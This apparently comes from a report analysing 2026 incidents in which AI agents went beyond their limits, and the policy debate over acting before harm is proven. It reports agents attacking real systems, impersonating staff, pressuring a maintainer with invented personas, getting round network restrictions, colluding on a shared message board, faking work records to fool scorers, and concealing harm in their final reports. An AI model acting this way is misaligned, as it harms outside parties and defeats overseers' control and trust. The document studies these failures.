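UK AISI found its clearest example of overstepping in a test that was not designed to study conduct. In July 2026 it was comparing two practice networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. The institute had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking.

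On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines. The team stopped every run within an hour and reviewed them all. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
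| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being careful.

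Dividing the columns gives a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't reliably measure propensity, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the first agent had failed to get online, some of the later runs might have had no incidents.

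The task's setup explains part of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing it could succeed only by going outside the task's limits. Nobody had told the agents to stay out of other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute is unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that the people they were contacting were real.

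### A simulated supply-chain attack

That uncertainty is harder to remove than the danger to strangers, which an evaluator can avoid by simulating the internet. UK AISI used a simulated internet to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on outside software that was not part of its task.

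| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

UK AISI then ran the test again with clearer instructions, which limited the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. This second version addresses the objection that nobody had told the agents where to stop.

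Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first protects an operator only if a person answers or the automated reply is no.

OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two models, reporting that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

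Both results could be right, because an average over ordinary work can improve while the worst behaviour becomes more common. Suppose that one task in 1,000 resembles UK AISI's test, and that Sol is flagged on 0.2% of the others and Astra on 0.1%. In 100,000 tasks, Sol would get about 206 flags and Astra about 129, so Astra would look safer. But around 29 of Astra's flags would be for completed supply-chain attacks, compared with 6 of Sol's.

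UK AISI says the main limitation of its test is that models can recognise they are in a simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own evaluations. A model's behaviour in a test could therefore be either more or less harmful than in real use, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI considered it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

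### An impossible task and a real website

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested agents with their built-in safeguards on. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* explains that the task was impossible because the problems didn't exist. The company also repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

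On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator logins and private records, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, which may be the count for the whole experiment. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and set up a "hotline" so the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, the agents had sent 487 messages and 36,411 requests, or more than three requests a second. In some of the messages, the agents claimed to be Epoch AI employees.

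The next day, Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI what was happening, and the two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. Some agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs tightened the network restrictions several times, but agents got round them and set up a shared message board to exchange methods. *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in the last phase Trajectory Labs cut the agents off from the internet completely, and some of them tried to disable a mock device that appeared to be blocking their access. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

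Which model the agents used is less certain than what they did. Trajectory Labs says they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but GeekWeek reports that Epoch AI has not independently verified this. Epoch AI could see the requests arriving at its website, which is good evidence of what the agents did there, but it could not see the machines that sent them.

Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or to impersonate anyone. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that the company admits it did not obtain Epoch AI's consent and relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards, without adding its own. The company now recommends fully isolated environments for all tests of misalignment, even when the model is already public and the task has nothing to do with hacking.

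The experiment shows that agents with their usual safeguards can go far beyond an innocent request. It is less informative about how often they would. The impossible task and the instruction never to give up both encouraged the agents to overstep, and running the same task without that instruction would help separate their effects.

### Whether the tests are fair

Some researchers think that results like these mostly reflect what the testers did. Stokel-Walker interviewed Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute about the 122 runs for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. She thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Out-Law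 reports a more cynical suspicion, that such incidents are stunts to show off the models' power.

The stunt theory is hard to apply to UK AISI, because it has no product to sell and had to explain why its machines were being used to attack strangers. Mitchell's objection is stronger, because the institute says its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and few businesses would switch off a model's filters and tell it to break into a network.

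Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI, replies that agents from several developers keep choosing methods their operators haven't authorised. He says the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and haven't managed it. The Trajectory Labs study also partly answers the objection, since the safeguards were on and the task was about mathematics.

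Ordinary work contains milder versions of the same pressures. A customer may ask for a file that no longer exists, or a manager may write "don't stop until this is fixed" without thinking about what that permits. Anthropic points out that developers already let agents make decisions without human input. Its examples include OpenClaw, which gives an agent broad permissions over a person's tools and accounts, and an agent that runs a small shop in an office.

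Even if agents rarely face pressure to overstep, they can overstep many times when they handle enough tasks. If a company gives its agents a million tasks a month and one in 10,000 is impossible, the agents will receive 100 impossible tasks. If they overstep on 20% of those, that makes 20 cases a month. The company can't assume that a rate measured in a laboratory applies to its own agents, but it can count how many impossible tasks they receive and record what they do with them.

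Artificial tests can also miss behaviour that appears in ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after a 24-hour review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring. Long jobs on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is necessary, but that control should depend mainly on releasing a model in stages and monitoring what it does.

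These studies are best treated as proof that a behaviour is possible, and as rough comparisons between models under the same conditions. They don't measure how often the behaviour would occur in an office that uses the same model to pay invoices.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

An organisation that can't run its own experiments might choose an agent by its scores on published safety benchmarks, but the choice would depend heavily on which benchmark it used. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and tests twelve models on four of them, covering obedience to harmful requests, prompt injection, and goal misalignment.

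Kendall's W measures how closely the benchmarks agree in ranking the models. It is 1 if every benchmark ranks them in the same order and 0 if every model has the same average rank. W was 0.10 here, lower than the 0.25 that random rankings on four benchmarks would give on average. The p-value was 0.94, which means that chance alone would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

The benchmarks may still be good, because a model can be good at refusing to help criminals and poor at ignoring hidden text on a web page. The check covered only twelve models, so it could also have missed some weak agreement between the benchmarks. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any single "safety score" for an agent and to look for a benchmark that tests the particular harm in question.

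There may not be a good benchmark for overstepping. Li, Fung and colleagues found that the field concentrates on risks from outside the agent, such as attacks and harmful requests, and tests less for risks that come from the agent itself. They also found that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe a model appears. Both findings support METR's decision to give little weight to propensity benchmarks and look mainly at what agents had done in real work and on hard tasks.

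### What the surroundings allow

In the 122 runs, the most important permission was internet access. UK AISI had granted it so that the agents could download tools, but it also let them contact strangers. The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. An operator could apply the same rule whenever it moves an agent to a newer model, which may be able to do harm with permissions that were safe before.

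A list of permissions also leaves out affordances that nobody meant to provide. UK AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Studying affordances therefore means having an agent, or a person playing one, search the environment for what it can find and reach. UK AISI has also released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes.

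Some limits exist only as text, and an agent can lose them. When a long job fills the model's context window, the scaffolding replaces earlier text with a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. This can happen without an attacker, even after the agent has followed the instruction for hours.

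The hotel's £500 cap on payments to new accounts could be a written instruction of this kind, or the bank could enforce it. To test the written rule, the hotel would have to run long jobs, with awkward suppliers and impossible budgets, and count the violations. To test the bank's limit, it would only have to attempt a £501 payment to a new account and see whether it goes through. The bank's limit would also still apply if the agent forgot the rule, misread it or found a reason to ignore it, as long as the agent couldn't change the limit.

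## How to check the categories against real incidents

The working list has six categories: misuse, hijacking, error, overstepping, interaction and slow harm. Real incidents are a good check on them because nobody chooses what goes wrong in an incident, whereas an evaluator chooses what a test contains. However, the incident with the most public evidence began as a test.

### The Hugging Face breach

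In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent shows success by retrieving secret data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in.

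Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in a service that the agents used to install software, and others found it and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got onto the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They gained control of parts of those systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

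Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got its flag improperly. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

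The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined in anyway, because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agent's actions. The fakes METR saw were small trials, and where agents explained their interest in faking records, their aim was to fool the scoring program, not people.

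Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to discover the connection on 20 July, and the company disclosed it publicly the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In the five days between the two public disclosures, Hugging Face could reasonably have classified the attack as misuse by an unknown criminal.

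OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this around the end of that month. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

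The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the breach one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people could lose control of AI. Its brief notes that no human directed the individual steps, and that greater capability can help a misaligned system hide what it does. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also warns that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

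OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days by the panel's broad definition, but probably not by the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they sought power or survival for its own sake.

The breach fits overstepping, because it began with agents exceeding their limits when nobody had told them to. It also fits interaction, because METR thinks that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone. The working list sorts events by how the harm begins, so overstepping is the better label, but the accompanying note has to mention the collaboration, because the label alone would leave out the most alarming part of the case.

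### Breaches in other companies' evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

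The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four runs. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered in its reasoning that this might be a real attack, then dismissed the possibility. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

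Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It later changed its mind. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

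Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. This moves the incidents from error to overstepping on the working list. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the incident. Categories assigned in the first week after an incident should be easy to change.

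In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to the real internet.

Anthropic's later searches found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The same partner had built all four exercises. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but Anthropic's experiments show that the models' reasoning was also at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is therefore only partly right to conclude that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four independent model failures. Google and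 Meta have also had breaches during evaluations.

### Incidents involving public bodies

Australia began investigating in September 2026 after one of OpenAI's agents got into government health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, using a browser with a saved sign-in for the portal's restricted area. Agents built on five current models used the sign-in to enter that area in 14 of 15 runs. None did in 30 comparison runs without the hazard.

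The saved sign-in is an affordance that an operator could easily forget. Whether the real incident was overstepping or error depends on what the agent's instructions allowed and whether anything marked the area as off limits. Until an investigation settles that, the record should show both possibilities.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 included a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A false tip can waste police time and cast suspicion on an innocent person, though the operator may lose nothing.

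### A case of misuse, and the doubts about it

The best-known misuse of agents is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

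Some outside security researchers doubted that the attacks were as autonomous as Anthropic had said. Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check its account or look for the same attackers. The attackers had relied largely on common hacking tools, and most of their targets kept them out. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

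The percentage is hard to interpret even if it's accurate. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are routine searches that older software could run and 100 require judgement. An agent that does only the searches has done 90% of the actions but very little of the difficult work. The case is good evidence that skilled groups misuse agents, but much weaker evidence of what this group could have done without one.

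### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A news story about an agent deleting a database rarely establishes why it happened. Wang and colleagues treat each report as a claim about cause and test it with an experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports and compare them with the most detailed source available. Of the 253 incidents it collected, 76 needed a correction and 2 conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a report that an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

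Other agents then build two offline copies of the situation, identical except that only the first contains the hazard identified in the report as the cause. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In ROGUE-AI's first copy, the user asks the agent to fix a bug, and running the usual tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the second copy, known as a matched control, the task is the same but the tests use a temporary database.

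If *h* is the harm and *H* is the hazard, the effect of the hazard on a particular model is

Pr(*h* with *H* present) − Pr(*h* with *H* removed).

A program checks the final state of the database to determine whether harm occurred, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. In the Replit case, current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs, so the hazard raised the rate of harm by an estimated 50 percentage points. The control runs are needed because some tasks could lead to harm even without the hazard.

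Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 96 of the replications, or 89%. (The two 96s are a coincidence.) The five current models in the main runs, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, reproduced only 57 of the 108, so the 89% is not a finding about current models. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23. The last 16 worked only in later rounds, after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

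A replication counts as reproduced after a single harmful run, so the rates of harm are more informative. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. So the hazards blamed for the incidents do cause much of the harm, at least in these replications.

The wider catalogue contains 199 incidents in which an agent's own decision led to the harm. Of these, 72 caused harm in the real world, and most of the others were researchers' demonstrations or companies' own evaluations. The table gives the leading root causes.

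| Root cause | What went wrong | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent obeyed text from an unreliable source, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a serious step that should have needed confirmation or a limit | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
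| Untrusted component | It used a malicious or altered tool | 21 | Not given |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |

Most of the demonstrations involve prompt injection, but it is almost absent from the real incidents, where 62 of the 72 had no attacker. This is partly because Wang and colleagues leave out incidents in which the agent's owner intended the harm, so the 62 can't show that misuse is rare. Successful prompt injection is also harder to notice than a deleted database. If a thief uses hidden text to redirect a hotel's payment, the hotel may never learn how it happened.

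In most of the harmful runs in the replications, the agent was doing its task and didn't recognise an ordinary danger. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, a tool had already displayed the hazard, but the agent didn't mention it in its own text before acting in any of the 164. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. An operator may therefore gain more from fixing the agent's surroundings than from choosing among current models.

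Wang and colleagues also recreated the start of the Hugging Face breach, without the break-in. They ran 70 agents in separate environments and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish because another agent had the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, no agent posted, although the board was still running. In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite a rule against messaging. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so it doesn't show that the rule increased posting.

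### Which defences worked

Wang and colleagues tested warnings on the replications that each model had repeated most often.

| Change | Runs with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message, where there was one | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | About 2–62% |

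After every tool output, the agent saw the full warning, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. The warning worked best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and the researchers had incident reports to work from. An operator who knew that the tests would delete the live database would do better to change the tests.

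Other defences restrict the agent or check its actions. The next table adds up the results for all five models. In the adapted runs, the researchers changed the situation to get around the defence.

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
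| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Checks on tools did badly after adaptation when they were based on the form of an action rather than its effect. For example, a ban on one location doesn't protect copies of the same data elsewhere. A bank's cap on payments to new accounts is harder to get around this way.

The perfect score for confirmation overstates how well it would work with real users. In the test, a program played the user and approved only actions that were part of the task. A person can get tired or trust the agent too much, like the hotel manager who has stopped checking payments by December. With confirmation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of its tasks, 7 of 27 (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

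All these rates come from simulations. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in two real coding products, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all from the same incident. When a second AI system independently rebuilt 11 incidents, its versions agreed with the originals on only 6. ROGUE-AI is therefore more useful for testing a suspected cause than for predicting how often a product will fail.

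### Where the incidents fit

| Incident | Category | What people had foreseen | What was harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Error, or overstepping if the agent knowingly broke the rule | Agents with too much access can destroy data | A routine test could be the destructive step |
| Espionage campaign | Misuse | Attackers would use agents for hacking | How much of the work they would hand over |
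| Hugging Face breach | Overstepping, with interaction | Agents cheat on hard tasks and can hack | Hundreds would join an attack to learn how a test was scored |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Overstepping | Agents can attack real systems if they reach them | Reasoning that explained away evidence of a real target |
| Medicare portal | Overstepping or error | Agents use whatever access they find | Not yet clear |

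Researchers had already described the capabilities involved. Shevlane and colleagues listed cyber-offence and situational awareness in 2023, Hammond and colleagues warned about unwanted cooperation between agents, and METR had reported by early 2026 that agents routinely overreached to finish hard tasks. But few people seem to have put these together and expected the trouble to start inside an evaluation. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its limits. One investigator of the OpenAI breach, whose job is to study such risks, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

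OWASP's list of security risks came close to covering the incident at OpenAI with its entry on insecure communication between agents, but that entry is mainly about fake messages. The messages at OpenAI were mostly genuine, and the problem was that the agents could send them at all.

Some paths to harm still have no clear real example. None of these incidents involved agents that earned their own money and spread copies of themselves, pricing agents that colluded against customers, or a loss of control that people couldn't reverse. The Hugging Face incident is a partial example of sabotage inside an AI company, because the agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, though their aim was to pass the evaluation.

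Slow harm has no case either, but a catalogue of events could hardly record harm that builds up gradually. Rogue replication may have no cases because agents can't yet do it, while cases of slow harm and collusion may be missing only because nobody is in a position to notice them.

### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate, and could redact anything that wasn't public. The three investigators spent six days at the company and couldn't run the main model themselves. METR says it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by the conclusions.

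The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a thorough investigation would need, including access to every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of METR's report, a reader blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asks for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. A company that shares nothing would escape this criticism, which is a good argument for making such access compulsory after serious incidents.

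Companies that look harder for incidents and publish more of them will also appear to have more. Anthropic's products or evaluations feature in 53 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. These figures probably reflect how open each company is and how many users it has, as well as how safe its products are. The number of eligible incidents rose from 63 in all of 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but the use of agents and public interest in their failures may have grown too. Near misses would add useful evidence, as they do in aviation, but companies can easily keep them private. OpenAI's disclosure of one on 18 November 2026 is a welcome exception.

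The agents' own reports don't reliably supply the missing information. In 77 of its 136 harmful runs in ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message.

Discovery can also take months. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. When it published its first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The UN panel says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Delays in telling victims make these patterns even harder to identify.

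Even an accurate count is of little use without a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. One figure in circulation is six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Anthropic's original post has the same numbers but describes three incidents in six *runs*, four of which attacked the same company. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a million runs a day at that rate would produce

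1,000,000 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 43 harmful runs a day.

The arithmetic is correct, but the extrapolation is weak. The runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and the harmful ones all depended on one partner's mistake. Most people who use agents don't ask them to break into anything. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs halves the estimate to about 21 a day. With only three incidents, even if they were independent, chance alone would leave a 95% range of roughly 4 to 62 a day.

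The choice of denominator makes a much bigger difference. Anthropic knew of four cases, involving seven runs. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe. Of the 122 runs that UK AISI reviewed, 10 included unsanctioned actions, though many of these were less serious than a break-in.

| Source of the rate | Harmful runs | At a million runs a day |
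|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's runs with open internet access | 10 in 122 | About 82,000 a day |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 in 141,006 | About 43 a day |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 in 481 million | About one every 69 days |

None of these rates applies to office agents that pay invoices. Estimating how often those agents fail would require counting the jobs they do and the jobs that go wrong, including failures that nobody reports.

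## How to decide whether to act before there is proof of harm

Better figures on how often agents cause harm will take time to collect, and operators and governments have to choose safeguards in the meantime. Choosing to do nothing until the figures improve can also turn out badly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that don't work or even do harm, and these can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term but stresses the danger of waiting, because it might be too late to make the decision by the time policymakers have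 the evidence they need.

Neither document recommends acting early. The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but at the launch UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The dilemma alone does not justify his advice, because it includes reasons against both acting early and waiting.

### The case for preparing early

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they don't calculate either. Their argument has four premises: some harms cannot be undone, safeguards take time to build, capabilities may advance faster than the evidence about them, and early rules are easier to change than entrenched systems. Yoshua Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement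 among the three documents is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The fullest opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but gradually, and they think the usual ways of managing a powerful technology will mostly work. They dispute parts of all four premises.

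### Some harms cannot be undone

Learning from mistakes is reasonable when they can be reversed, as when an office can get a mistaken payment refunded. Bengio and colleagues worry about an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems, after which people could not use what they had learned.

One objection is that people can imagine endless irreversible disasters, and a society that prepared for all of them would have no money left for anything else. In the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin's summary, the UN panel warned that there is no guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is true of many other technologies too, so it can't justify a policy by itself.

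Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it was zero all along. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. In their example, a robot that breaks traffic laws because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be shut down long before anyone let it run a factory.

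Waiting made sense for the asteroid because astronomers could expect a much better answer years before 2032. Tests of AI agents offer no such assurance, because a system that recognises when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, could pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have the advantage of being able to examine a system's insides. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The UN panel concludes almost the opposite, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This is probably the most important factual disagreement between the two sides, and the control incidents of 2026 support the panel's view, at least for the controls that companies were using.

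The objection still applies to threats supported only by a story. Funders can ask anyone who wants money to prepare for a threat to explain step by step how it would cause harm, and to show that agents can already do some of those steps. Sabotage by agents inside an AI company meets that standard better than the scenario in which a machine turns the planet into paperclips.

### Safeguards take time to build

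A year's warning is little use if the safeguard takes two years to build. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power won't solve problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, and that these problems may need breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

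Agents also change while a safeguard is being built. If their time horizon on software tasks kept doubling every four to seven months, the range the UN panel cites, after two years of work on a safeguard agents could do tasks 11 to 64 times as long as they could at the start.

This arithmetic also supports the sceptics, since a safeguard designed for today's agents may be useless against agents two years from now. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is more time than the capability figures suggest. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow because businesses have to build products, retrain staff and deal with regulators. They accept in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that this doesn't apply to attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for an organisation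 to adopt anything.

Besides attackers, another exception is harm that begins inside the developer, because slow adoption by customers gives no protection against it. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that carried out the attack.

### Capabilities may outrun the evidence

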